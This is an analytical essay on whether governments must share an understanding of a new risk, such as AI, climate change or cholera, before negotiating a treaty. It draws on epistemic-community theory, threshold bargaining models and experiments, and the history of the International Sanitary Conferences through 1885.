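# Whether governments must share an understanding of a new global risk before they negotiate a treaty on it

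## What does it mean to say that shared understanding must come first?

Since the nineteenth century, governments have tried to write treaties against dangers that cross borders, among them cholera, nuclear weapons, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. When a danger is new, negotiators often disagree about whether it exists, what causes it and how to respond, or each expects the harm to fall on somebody else. Many scholars and diplomats think that governments must have a shared understanding of a new risk before they can negotiate an effective treaty on it. This view is the understanding-first claim. "Shared understanding" means that the negotiating governments and their advisers agree enough about whether a danger exists, how it arises and whom it would harm to be able to compare possible rules.

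The claim now has a prominent version in the debate about artificial intelligence. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that effective coordination between countries "demands" a shared and scientifically rigorous understanding of the risks. They draw on older issues such as climate change and biodiversity, where they write that shared scientific understanding has been a "precondition for progress". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) repeat that phrase in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, their review of proposals for AI treaties. In August 2025, a year after the report, the United Nations adopted a resolution forming an International Scientific Panel on AI (The Global Observatory, *Four Ways the International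 Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, 2025).

If governments must share an understanding of a new global risk before they negotiate a treaty on it, diplomats who open talks early are wasting their time. If they don't need to, waiting for consensus means years in which no limits apply. But people use the word "precondition" for at least four different claims about shared understanding.

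### Four claims behind one word

Calling shared understanding a "precondition" ordinarily means that governments cannot make a treaty without it. If this is true, such understanding must have come before every treaty on a new risk, and a single treaty that governments signed while deeply disagreeing about the danger would refute it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert networks, gave the best-known scholarly version of the claim: before states can act together on a problem, they "must reach some consensus about the nature and the scope of the problem". Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) quote that line in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a survey of theories about international rules, and refer to a "minimum" of collective understanding.

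The claim that shared understanding must come first depends on how much understanding governments need to share. *Negotiating in the Balkans* (Pantev, 2000) reports two views that are in tension. Harold Saunders, who wrote from experience of Arab-Israeli diplomacy, held that talks will certainly fail unless the parties share some definition of the problem. Janice Gross Stein, who drew on five case studies, found that parties defined a problem on their way to the table but did not share a diagnosis of it. If governments need only agree on what problem to discuss, the claim is nearly trivial, because any negotiation needs a subject. If they must also agree on its causes, the claim is bold and can be tested against history.

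The argument also becomes circular if a historian takes the signing of a treaty as proof that the signatories shared an understanding of the risk, because no treaty could then be a counterexample. Hasenclever and colleagues record a similar complaint from the political scientist Robert Keohane, who asked how anyone could establish that an understanding was shared, and to what standard. The evidence has to come from outside the treaty, such as what delegates said at the time, what their scientists published and what their ministries believed.

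The converse claim is that shared understanding is sufficient, so that once governments agree about a danger, a treaty will follow. Hardly anyone defends this explicitly, though people come close when they treat an expert panel as all that is missing. The claim is refuted if governments firmly agree about a danger and no treaty follows. We have good reason to expect such cases, because governments can understand a bargain and still dislike their share of it. Hasenclever and colleagues describe Joseph Grieco's study of a set of trade codes between the European Community and the United States. Two of the codes, on government procurement and technical barriers, would have left the Europeans better off in absolute terms. Grieco argues that they failed because Europe's competitors stood to gain even more.

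A more modest claim is that shared understanding makes a treaty better, so negotiations that begin with more agreement about the danger should more often produce rules that address the real cause and that governments keep. Because this claim describes a tendency, refuting it would take a comparison of many negotiations in which the better-informed ones did no better or did worse. Worse results are a serious possibility. Oran Young, a theorist of international institutions, argued that a "veil of uncertainty" can help because governments that cannot yet tell who will win or lose from a rule may find a fair one easier to accept. If so, good science that arrives before a deal is reached could make agreement harder by showing each country exactly what it stands to lose.

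The remaining claim is that non-governmental bodies must build the shared understanding before official talks, rather than delegates building it during them. This claim would fail if a body that governments control had built the understanding, or if delegates who disagreed at the opening session had learned from one another during the talks. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, cite research that points to the second possibility, that scientific discussions within a negotiation promote shared understanding and trust.

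Pouget and colleagues do not hold this last claim in its strict form. They recommend that policymakers take part in the UN's AI panel, as they do in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Bargaining also came before assessment in the UN panel's own case, because member states first had to negotiate its terms, in a process that The Global Observatory calls arduous.

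Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, evidence that treaties work better when governments are well informed does not show that governments should refuse to talk until they are well informed.

### From a first suspicion to a treaty

Several kinds of activity can take place between the first suspicion of a danger and a treaty, and writers on AI often treat them as one. An everyday example helps distinguish them. Suppose two apartment buildings share a wall and a crack has appeared in it.

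The structural engineers whom both sets of owners might call belong to an **epistemic community**, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes, tests of validity and policy aims, and whose advice governments take. The engineers agree on why walls crack, what counts as a sound measurement, and that owners should repair a wall before it falls. Haas's theory is that officials turn to such networks for advice when they are uncertain. He stresses that the members need not be natural scientists. Economists or arms-control specialists can also form an epistemic community.

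A **scientific assessment** is a formal review of existing evidence written for decision makers. The owners would have one if they commissioned a survey of the wall and posted the result in both lobbies. Clark and colleagues think it matters that the result is public, which distinguishes an assessment from private advice to an official. The IPCC's reports are the usual example. In *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, Pouget (2024) traces that panel, founded in 1988, to scientists' meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985.

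Suppose two retired chairs, one from each owners' committee, meet for coffee to talk about the wall. Their meeting is the equivalent of a **Track II dialogue**, which is an unofficial discussion between experts or former officials of different countries who cannot commit their governments. The chairs can tell their own committees what the other side fears, but they can't promise any money. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) mentions roughly this kind of meeting, where Western and Chinese AI scientists discussed "red lines", or limits that nobody should cross.

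**Prenegotiation** is the period before formal talks in which parties define the problem and decide whether to bargain. The two committees exchange notes about whether the crack is one problem or two and who should come to a meeting. Pantev quotes William Zartman's definition, in which the period starts when one party considers negotiating and tells the other, and ends when they agree to formal talks or one of them drops the idea. Surveys and coffee meetings can happen during this period, but they can also continue long after formal talks start.

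Finally, the owners might agree to keep the wall standing and meet every spring, but decide each building's share of the bill later. That resembles a **framework convention**, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The standard example is the UN climate convention, which, according to Scholefield and colleagues, aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations and created a conference of its members to adopt protocols.

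Framework conventions make it harder to test whether shared understanding is necessary, because governments can sign one while they still dispute causes and costs, and leave the contested numbers for later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose proposal for an AI convention Scholefield and colleagues review, count this as an advantage, since negotiators can make each obligation as specific as political will and technical certainty allow. They also warn that a convention can be too broad to matter, and advise governments to list the intended protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them. Someone who believes understanding must come first can fairly reply that the claim is about effective treaties, and that a convention without limits isn't one.

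### Signed, ratified, obeyed

That reply depends on what "effective" means. Delegates sign a treaty once they have agreed on its text, but signing alone usually doesn't oblige a country to carry it out. The country must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound by it, and in many countries this requires a vote in parliament. Even then, the government may not comply, meaning do what the treaty requires. In the apartment buildings, the two chairs' signatures correspond to signing, the owners' vote to ratification, and paying the mason to compliance.

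Governments can comply fully with international rules that fail to achieve their purpose. Hasenclever and colleagues distinguish two overlapping senses in which such rules can be effective: the members keep them, and the rules achieve their purpose. If governments cap a pollutant at a level that all of them already meet, all will comply but the air will be no cleaner. To judge whether rules achieved their purpose, a historian has to estimate what governments would have done without them. Clark and colleagues began with the same test for scientific assessments, asking whether governments adopted policies that they would not otherwise have adopted.

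A treaty signed amid deep disagreement refutes the claim that governments cannot reach a treaty without shared understanding. It refutes the understanding-first claim, which concerns effective treaties, only if the treaty also worked. If governments signed a weak treaty while they disputed the danger, then strengthened it ten years later when their scientists agreed, the case would suggest that strong rules require shared understanding but that talks can begin without it. Classifying the case only as "treaty" or "no treaty" would leave out the evidence about strong rules.

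### What makes a risk new

Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of millions of them. A new risk has few or no past cases, which is partly why its causes are disputed. Harm may occur before there is proof, so governments that wait for certainty are also taking a gamble.

Haas's two examples of the uncertainty this produces are how to avert nuclear destruction and how to respond to hypothesised threats to the invisible ozone layer. In both cases, officials needed an explanation of how a physical or social process works, as well as a guess at what other governments intended, and few could produce that explanation themselves.

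AI has the same features. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI systems, and how soon that could happen. They also describe a dispute about what counts as proof that a system is dangerous or safe. Luca Righetti argues that a model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous, since a system that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of what non-experts can do with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to supply evidence that a system is safe.

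These two positions differ on what governments would have to understand together. Under Righetti's approach, governments must agree on a finding of danger before they intervene. Under Miotti and Wasil's, they need to agree only that nobody has shown the systems to be safe, which they could do while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

### The trouble with learning from successes

Researchers cannot reproduce a treaty negotiation at full scale in a laboratory, so much of the evidence has to come from history. History is a poor test here because governments have seldom negotiated about a danger that was new to all of them. The few cases differ in what the negotiators knew, but also in the cost of the remedy, the number of countries and the balance of power. Researchers also choose their cases with hindsight, and they have far more archives and histories to draw on for negotiations that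 ended in famous treaties than for those that never began.

A historian who studies only successful treaties can refute the claim that shared understanding is strictly necessary, but cannot learn whether it is sufficient or even whether it helps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that shared understanding came first in nine of ten successful treaties. The tenth shows that it is not strictly necessary. Whether it helps depends on the negotiations that failed. If ten failed, and nine of those also began with shared understanding, then half of the negotiations with it succeeded (9 of 18), and so did half of those without it (1 of 2), so it made no difference. If only two of the ten failures had begun with shared understanding, the same ten successes would give success rates of 9 in 11 with it and 1 in 9 without it.

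The scholarship has this weakness to varying degrees. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, finds that most research on epistemic communities consists of single-case studies focused narrowly on groups of scientists. The contributors to Haas's volume did better by comparing countries where expert networks were active with countries where they were not, though the volume covers only seven networks, two of which do not fully meet his definition. Clark and colleagues deliberately included assessments that had little effect, such as the global reports on climate and biodiversity that carried much less weight in India than in developed countries. They present their work as exploring propositions rather than testing hypotheses, and warn that some findings may be artifacts of a particular case.

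Pouget and colleagues give two examples, climate change and biodiversity, and governments concluded conventions on both. These examples therefore cannot show how often governments have agreed about a danger and then signed nothing, which would require looking at negotiations that failed.

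## Why might uncertainty about a danger block agreement, and when might it help?

A government facing a new danger may not know what it wants, though most theories of bargaining assume that it does. An industry ministry that can't tell whether a solvent damages the atmosphere doesn't know whether a ban would protect its citizens or close factories for nothing, so it doesn't know what to ask for or what to offer. This is probably the best reason to think governments must understand a danger before they negotiate. But a government that doesn't yet know what its interests are also has no particular reason to obstruct a treaty. Uncertainty can block agreement or ease it, depending largely on what governments are uncertain about.

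### How experts might bring governments together

Haas built his theory of expert networks, which he calls epistemic communities, around uncertainty. Officials often look for help only after a crisis shows them how little they understand. The specialists they consult explain how the danger arises and what is likely to happen if governments act or wait. Ministers use that explanation to work out their country's interests, and sometimes discover interests they did not know they had. The specialists also propose some policies and rule out others as unworkable, which leaves ministers fewer to choose from. Some specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. If the specialists in several countries belong to the same epistemic community, they give similar advice. Governments that began without firm positions then adopt similar ones,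 which makes a treaty easier to reach.

On this account, ministers don't need to understand the chemistry, but they do need advisers who agree with those of other governments. Uncertainty helps up to a point because it makes ministers listen to their advisers. Haas reasons that in a confusing situation leaders struggle to identify their allies or judge which strategy will keep them in power, so ordinary power politics constrains them less and they may try something new.

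Haas does not claim that experts usually get their way. Leaders may consult them only to justify a policy they have already chosen, or may cite uncertain data as a reason to wait. When experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. In Haas's volume, John Ikenberry studies the economists who planned the British-American settlement after the Second World War, and Haas concludes from this study that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Some disagreement within a network may be tolerable, since the arms-control specialists described in *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) were a collection of factions with some common ground. Haas also accepts that experts can agree and be wrong, in which case they would lead governments to agree on a mistake.

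The negotiation scholar James Sebenius (1992) complained in a commentary for the same journal issue, *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, that scholars who ask only whether governments cooperated overlook who gained how much and whether a better deal was available. He saw the experts as a coalition in a bargain. They sit in different governments but want the same policy, and like any coalition they have to recruit allies and overcome opponents.

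Suppose chemists in two countries agree that a solvent should be banned, but one country makes the solvent and the other only buys it. The chemists' agreement may convince both governments that a ban is worth having. It doesn't settle whether producers get two years or ten to close their plants, or who compensates them. If Sebenius is right, shared understanding can help governments see that some deal would benefit them all, but they still have to bargain over which one. Shared understanding is therefore probably not sufficient for agreement, even where Haas's mechanism works as he describes.

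### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

For one kind of danger, a simple model provides a way to calculate how much uncertainty is too much, which neither scholar offers. In this model, a catastrophe occurs once some activity passes a threshold, and governments can prevent it only if together they limit that activity enough.

Imagine ten identical states that would each lose 20 in the catastrophe. A state loses 1 for each unit of restraint it provides. Suppose everyone knows that it takes 100 units to prevent the catastrophe, and each state provides ten. A state that drops out saves 10, but the total falls to 90, the catastrophe happens and the state loses 20. No state wants to drop out, so the arrangement needs no enforcement. Doing nothing is also stable, because a state acting alone would have to give up 100 to avoid losing 20. The states only need to settle on the good outcome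 together, and talking should help them do that. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit of restraint cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth 0.2 to the state that provides it (1 per cent of 20) and 2 to all ten states together. Since a unit costs 1, it benefits the group, but no single state will provide it. Complete safety would take 150 units, or 15 from each state to avoid a loss of 20, so all the states would be better off if they all contributed. But each does better still by leaving the restraint to the others, so none of them contributes and the catastrophe occurs. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party gains by not contributing, whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if they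 had cooperated.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out where the coordination game turns into the prisoners' dilemma. Let X be each state's loss in the catastrophe, c the cost of a unit of restraint, and b the benefit that a unit brings to every state whether or not the catastrophe occurs, such as slightly slower warming. Let R be the width of the range in which the threshold may lie. Full restraint is stable only if

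R ≤ X / (c − b)

Each unit provided within the range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, which is worth X/R to the state that provides it. The state will provide the unit only if X/R plus b is at least c, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. In the example, X is 20, c is 1 and b is zero, so the states can cope with a range of up to 20 units, such as 90 to 110, but a range of 100 units is far too wide.

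The formula also implies that states can tolerate more uncertainty when restraint costs less. If a unit of restraint cost 0.1 instead of 1, the same ten states could tolerate a range of 200 units, so not knowing whether the threshold was 50 or 150 would no longer stop them.

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less. If each state might lose anything from 10 to 30, with an average of 20, a state that drops out still saves 10 and expects to lose 20, as long as everyone knows the threshold. Scientists could therefore spend years refining damage estimates without changing any government's incentive to hold back.

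In both versions of the example, the ten states agree that the danger exists, and they agree on how it arises, whom it would harm and how unsure they are. Their shared understanding is as complete as the science allows, but they still fail when the threshold is vague.

### What happened when people played the game

Real people might not behave like the states in the model, so economists and psychologists have had people play it as a game for money. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the original experiment in 2008, with thirty groups of six students. Each student received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone faced a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing the remainder, and the experimenters told them which at the start. Five of ten groups reached the target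 when the probability was 90 per cent, one of ten when it was 50, and none when it was 10.

Some of those failures were sensible. A player who contributes a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody contributes anything, a player keeps €36 on average at the 10 per cent risk, so those groups had little reason to pay. At 50 per cent, the average is €20, the same as for paying the fair share. At 90 per cent, it is only €4, yet half the groups still failed, even though the players knew the threshold, the odds and the loss exactly.

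Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested how inequality and communication affect such groups. They had 240 students, again in groups of six, play a version of the game with a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made everybody's contributions for the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took the same amount from each player. In the other half it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving "poor" players with €28 and "rich" players with €40. In some groups, players could also make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, after the third and seventh rounds.

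Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. With announcements, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups reached it. Players announced only what they meant to do, so the announcements added no information about the danger. With ten groups in each condition, the rise from two to six among unequal groups could be partly luck, and it is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

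The unequal groups also support Sebenius's complaint about distribution. In the groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should contribute more, 90 per cent of poor players and 62 per cent of rich players agreed. All the players had the same facts about the threat, but their views of a fair split still varied with their wealth.

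Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the danger. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's contributions fell short of a threshold, each member lost a further sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both non-binding, and then chose their contributions once. A computerised spinning wheel settled any uncertain value. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg reported results for three narrower ranges of the threshold. By their formula, groups should have been able to avoid the loss with a range of up to 15.8 chips.

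| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 avoided the catastrophe |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 avoided it |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 were certain to avoid it; 6 had at least a 30 per cent chance |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | none avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | none avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | none avoided it; 1 cut the risk to 93 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | none avoided it; 3 cut the risk to 91, 86 and 80 per cent |

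Groups behaved much as the model implies. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous once the range passed the dividing line. The two papers probably draw on the same sessions for the extreme cases, the known threshold and the range of 100 to 200, because they report the same results for both, including the share of players who kept their pledges. They should not be counted as two independent tests of those cases.

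When the students knew the threshold, they proposed a group target of 152 chips on average and contributed 151. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they proposed 166 and contributed 77, and 82 per cent of them gave less than they had pledged. They said afterwards that they had used proposals to get others to contribute. When governments are unsure where the danger starts, an ambitious joint declaration may likewise be a poor guide to what any of them will do.

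Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that create their own incentives to join, rather than waiting for better science, partly because they think much of the uncertainty about climate thresholds will never go away. Members can restrict trade with countries that stay outside, as they did under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. They can also adopt a technical standard that becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, which is how a treaty on pollution from ships reduced the oil that tankers release into the sea. Either method can make joining worthwhile even for a government that doubts whether the threshold is near. An uncertain threshold therefore rules out a treaty that relies only on fear of the catastrophe, but not these other designs.

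Two later experiments partly support the original result. In the earlier one, reported in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 40 groups of six people from an Australian university played ten rounds, and each person had $40 to spend. Some groups knew that they had to collect $120. Others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240, and they cooperated less. Halfway through, some of these groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 had no effect, but narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions and the chance of success, though not reliably. The paper also cites an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold at all. Vague knowledge of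 a possible catastrophe may therefore encourage more cooperation than ignorance of it, even if not enough to prevent it.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, the larger follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, found that most groups still cooperated when the threshold was uncertain. The researchers recruited 750 people online, put them into 150 groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens. When the threshold was exactly 100 tokens, all 25 groups reached it. When it lay between 50 and 150, 20 of 25 groups still collected 100, and contributions were not significantly lower. The ten imaginary states gave up altogether when they faced the same range. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that their range was narrower than those in earlier repeated games, and that groups settled on the cooperative outcome. This game also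 ran for ten rounds, so players could see whether others were keeping their word.

Groups struggled again when the target was more expensive. When they had to collect 150 tokens, three-quarters of everything they owned, only 16 of 25 groups managed it, even though they knew the threshold exactly. When groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, seven of 25 collected 150. Other groups began with a range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. Of the 25 groups given the most precise warning, a range of 145 to 155, nine reached 150, not significantly more than among the groups that knew only the range of 100 to 200 throughout. Hurlstone and colleagues believe that this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough when the remedy is expensive. The results of the late warnings also suggest that precise knowledge can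 arrive too late to help.

### Signing before the winners are known

In the threshold model, every state stands to lose the same amount. Most dangers would hurt some countries more than others, and research often shows which ones. If Oran Young is right that governments agree more easily behind a "veil of uncertainty", when they can't tell how they will be affected, they may do better to sign a treaty before that research is done.

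Uncertainty can help states agree when they do not know which of them will benefit more. Suppose that a rule would cost two states 4 each and bring a benefit of 10 to one and 2 to the other. If each thinks it has an even chance of receiving the larger benefit, both expect a benefit of 6 for a cost of 4, so both sign. If scientists find out before the signing which state will receive 10, that state becomes keener to sign, but the other would lose 2 and refuses. The rule would still be worth having for the pair, because it would bring 12 in benefits for 8 in costs.

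Compensation could make the rule acceptable to both states. The lucky state gains 6 and the unlucky one loses 2, so the lucky state could pay the other any amount between 2 and 6 and leave neither worse off. But the lucky state's parliament may refuse to send money abroad, or the unlucky state may exaggerate its losses and hold out for more. With many states, each beneficiary may wait for another to pay. Governments can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on compensation before they know who will need it, as with insurance.

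The uncertainty must also last long enough. If the scientists report after the signing but before parliament votes on ratification, the unlucky state can still refuse to ratify. A state that has already ratified may comply grudgingly or withdraw. Negotiators who want to benefit from uncertainty therefore need a treaty that still binds governments once the facts are known, but a government that foresees this may be slow to sign.

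Na and Shin (1998) modelled three states bargaining over pollution and found that the states do better on average if they negotiate before they learn how much each will benefit from a clean-up.

Learning how serious a danger is looks much safer when the danger threatens everyone equally. Suppose a rule would cost two states 4 each, and would bring each of them 12 if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. The odds are even. If they sign without knowing, each can expect to gain 2. If they find out first, they sign only when the danger is real, so they avoid the cost of a rule they don't need. Each then gains 8 half of the time, for an average of 4.

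Kolstad and Ulph (2008) found that even this kind of learning can backfire when states can stay outside a treaty and still benefit from what its members do. In an invented example, ten states can each make one cut in pollution, which costs that state 1 and brings every state the same benefit. Treaty members make their cuts only if the members as a group gain from them. If the danger is severe and each cut brings every state 0.6, two members are enough, because together they gain 1.2 from a cut that costs 1. Both stay, because if either left, the other would stop cutting. A third state stays out, because it would get 1.2 for free outside the treaty and only 0.8 inside it. If the danger is mild and the benefit is 0.3, it takes four members to make a cut worthwhile, and four states sign, twice as many as when the danger is severe.

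If the danger is equally likely to be severe or mild and the states must sign without knowing which, each state expects a benefit of 0.45 from each cut, and three of them sign. All ten states together then gain 10.5 on average. If they learn the truth first, they gain 10 from a two-member treaty when the danger is severe and 8 from a four-member treaty when it is mild. That averages 9, which is 1.5 less than they gain by signing without knowing.

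This conclusion assumes a weak treaty that neither rewards members nor penalizes outsiders. Trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol would change the incentives to join. Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) also narrowed the pessimistic result. In their analysis, learning does harm mainly when it reveals how benefits are distributed, and suitable transfers between states can offset that harm. The case for negotiating early is therefore strongest when research is about to reveal winners and losers and governments have no practical way to compensate the losers. Governments have more to gain from learning more before they negotiate when compensation is easy or when they don't yet know whether the danger is real.

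### Knowing the danger and knowing the rival

When states compete to build a dangerous technology, better information about how far ahead or behind their rivals are can make them less careful, even if everyone understands the danger perfectly.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled a race between teams trying to build advanced AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster becomes. They found that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

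Disclosing developers' capabilities is most dangerous when the race between them is close, and could help when one is far ahead. Suppose that two developers have capability scores of 10 and 9. Each can spend up to 5 points on precautions, and whoever has the higher score left wins. If neither knows the other's score, the leader may spend several points on precautions. Once both scores are public, the leader can see that it can spend almost nothing on precautions if it wants to be sure of winning, and the other developer can see that it might win by spending less on them. If the scores were 10 and 4, publishing them would encourage precautions, because the leader could spend all 5 points and still win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have studied this kind of information in technology races between states.

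An international panel that explains how AI systems fail would mainly inform governments about the danger. A panel that publishes how far each country's developers have got would inform them about their rivals, and the argument for shared understanding supports that much less. The two kinds of information are hard to separate, because a test of whether a system can help with a cyberattack also measures how capable the system is. Governments will also have to learn about each other eventually, because once they have a treaty, they will want to check that the others are keeping it.

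### From students to states

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an anonymous volunteer playing for a few tens of euros, but the results are still of some use. Within each experiment, the researchers changed one thing, such as the width of the range, and kept the rest the same, which no historian of treaties can do. If an incentive keeps people from cooperating when the rules are simple and the stakes are clear, there is reason to worry about governments that face the same incentive. The direction of an effect is much more likely to carry over to governments than its size.

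The size of the effect varies even between similar laboratory experiments. Tavoni and colleagues' equal groups without announcements faced the same 50 per cent risk and €120 target as the middle condition of Milinski's experiment. Five of their ten groups succeeded, compared with one of ten in Milinski's, possibly because the computer had already collected €36 on their behalf. If a head start like that can change the success rate so much, these tables can't give the probability of a climate or AI treaty. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether giving up half of one's tokens resembles what countries would have to give up to limit warming. Tavoni and colleagues add that climate change has no single known threshold and that many of its effects will arrive gradually.

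Governments also differ from individual players because they contain ministries that disagree, leaders who answer to voters, and delegates who take instructions from home. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski came closer to this by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played three games in a row. But these groups of students had no coal industry or parliament to influence their decisions. On the other hand, governments can do things the players could not, such as write sanctions into a treaty, meet every year for decades, and link an environmental bargain to a trade deal. The experiments may therefore make cooperation look harder than it is.

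One study of actual negotiations fits the threshold model fairly well. Dietz (2015), in *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment*, compared two environmental problems on which states built international rules (long-lived toxic chemicals and the ozone layer) with two on which they did not (Arctic haze and forests). He found that states tolerated scientific uncertainty better when it affected only their estimates of the benefits and they expected the costs to be low. The formula implies something similar, because states can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty when restraint costs little. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but the study's agreement with the model is some reason to take both seriously.

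The threshold experiments did not test the situation that worries people most about new dangers, in which people disagree about whether a threshold exists or what would cause the catastrophe. All the players in a group received the same description of the threat from an experimenter they had no reason to distrust. The experiments show that people who share an understanding of a danger can still fail to act on it, but they cannot show whether people who disagree about its cause could reach an agreement that worked.

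## What happened when governments negotiated about cholera before agreeing on its cause?

For forty years, governments tried to write a treaty on cholera while their doctors disagreed about how people caught it. Their delegates met at eleven International Sanitary Conferences between 1851 and 1903, and the first six produced no lasting agreement.

Cholera, which could kill a healthy adult within a day, reached Europe around 1830 and came back in waves. Governments responded with quarantine, holding ships, passengers and cargo at port for days or weeks in case they carried disease. According to Fidler, in *The globalization of public health*, quarantine failed to stop cholera and angered merchants, who paid for the delays and urged their governments to act together. *International health work the beginnings* (2011) likewise describes the first cooperation as an attempt to reconcile growing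 trade and migration with the risk of infection. The delegates therefore wanted to keep cholera out and keep ships moving, and how far they could do both depended on how the disease spread.

### Two theories and two rules

Contagionists believed that cholera passed from the sick to the healthy, directly or on clothes and cargo. If they were right, a port could protect itself by keeping infected ships away, and a treaty should specify how long to hold them.

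Their opponents blamed miasma, or bad air, which they thought rose from filth and rotting matter in certain weather. They believed that cholera broke out in dirty towns regardless of which ships had called there, and that quarantine therefore only ruined trade and crowded healthy travellers into foul buildings. Their remedy was drains and clean streets, which a town could provide without a treaty.

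Many doctors held views in between. Max von Pettenkofer, a Munich professor and probably the most influential of them, thought that travellers carried a germ but that it became dangerous only after ripening in damp, polluted soil. He considered quarantine pointless, even though he accepted that people carried cholera from place to place.

A bacterium causes cholera, and people mostly swallow it in water contaminated with sewage. The London doctor John Snow had argued by 1849 that water spread the disease, but few of his colleagues believed him. The contagionists were right that travellers brought cholera, and the miasmatists were right that sanitation would stop it, so each side's remedy worked to some degree.

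### Forty years without a treaty

The first International Sanitary Conference opened in Paris in July 1851 with twelve states, according to Norman Howard-Jones's *The Scientific Background of the International Sanitary Conferences* (World Health Organization, 1975), or fourteen, according to *Early International Health Efforts*. Each state sent a physician and a diplomat, who voted separately and could cancel each other out. The British and Austrian physicians both argued that quarantine was useless against cholera, but they lost. After six months, the delegates finished a draft convention with 137 articles of regulations on plague, yellow fever and cholera. Only France, Portugal and Sardinia ratified it, and Portugal and Sardinia withdrew in 1865.

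France called a second conference in 1859 and this time invited only diplomats, but excluding doctors did not help much. Austria went to war with France and Sardinia within weeks of the opening. The remaining delegates signed a shorter text, but it never took effect.

In 1865 cholera killed thousands of pilgrims at Mecca. Survivors carried it by steamer to Egypt, and from there it reached Mediterranean ports within weeks. Delegates who met in Constantinople the next year agreed that the disease came from India and that travellers spread it. France then proposed to cut sea traffic between Arabia and Egypt whenever cholera broke out among the pilgrims. British and Ottoman delegates resisted, and no convention followed.

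At Vienna in 1874, delegates from 21 governments voted unanimously that people could transmit cholera, but they still could not agree on how to handle arriving ships. One group, mostly from northern Europe, wanted doctors to inspect the ships and remove only the sick, while many Mediterranean states wanted to keep quarantine. The conference recommended both systems and left each government to choose. The delegates also proposed a permanent commission to study epidemics, but their governments never set it up.

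The 1881 conference in Washington dealt mainly with yellow fever. The United States wanted its consuls to inspect ships in foreign ports before they sailed for America, and other governments refused.

### Rome, 1885

The Rome conference failed even though Robert Koch had already identified the cholera bacterium, which suggests that lack of proof of the cause was not the only obstacle to agreement. Koch had identified it in 1883 and 1884, working in Egypt and then Calcutta. The conference met soon after cholera had killed thousands of people in Naples. Twenty-eight governments sent delegates, and Koch was one of Germany's.

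The governments quarrelled over the Suez Canal, which had become the main route from India to Europe since it opened in 1869. By the 1880s, roughly three-quarters of the shipping that used it was British. Most of the other governments wanted officials at Suez to inspect ships arriving from the East. Britain replied that a ship sailing straight from Bombay to London touched no other European port and endangered only the British, who were content to inspect it at home. The British delegates also kept the cause of cholera off the agenda, so the conference never debated the discovery that might have settled the question. The delegates adjourned in June and planned to resume in November, but they never reconvened.

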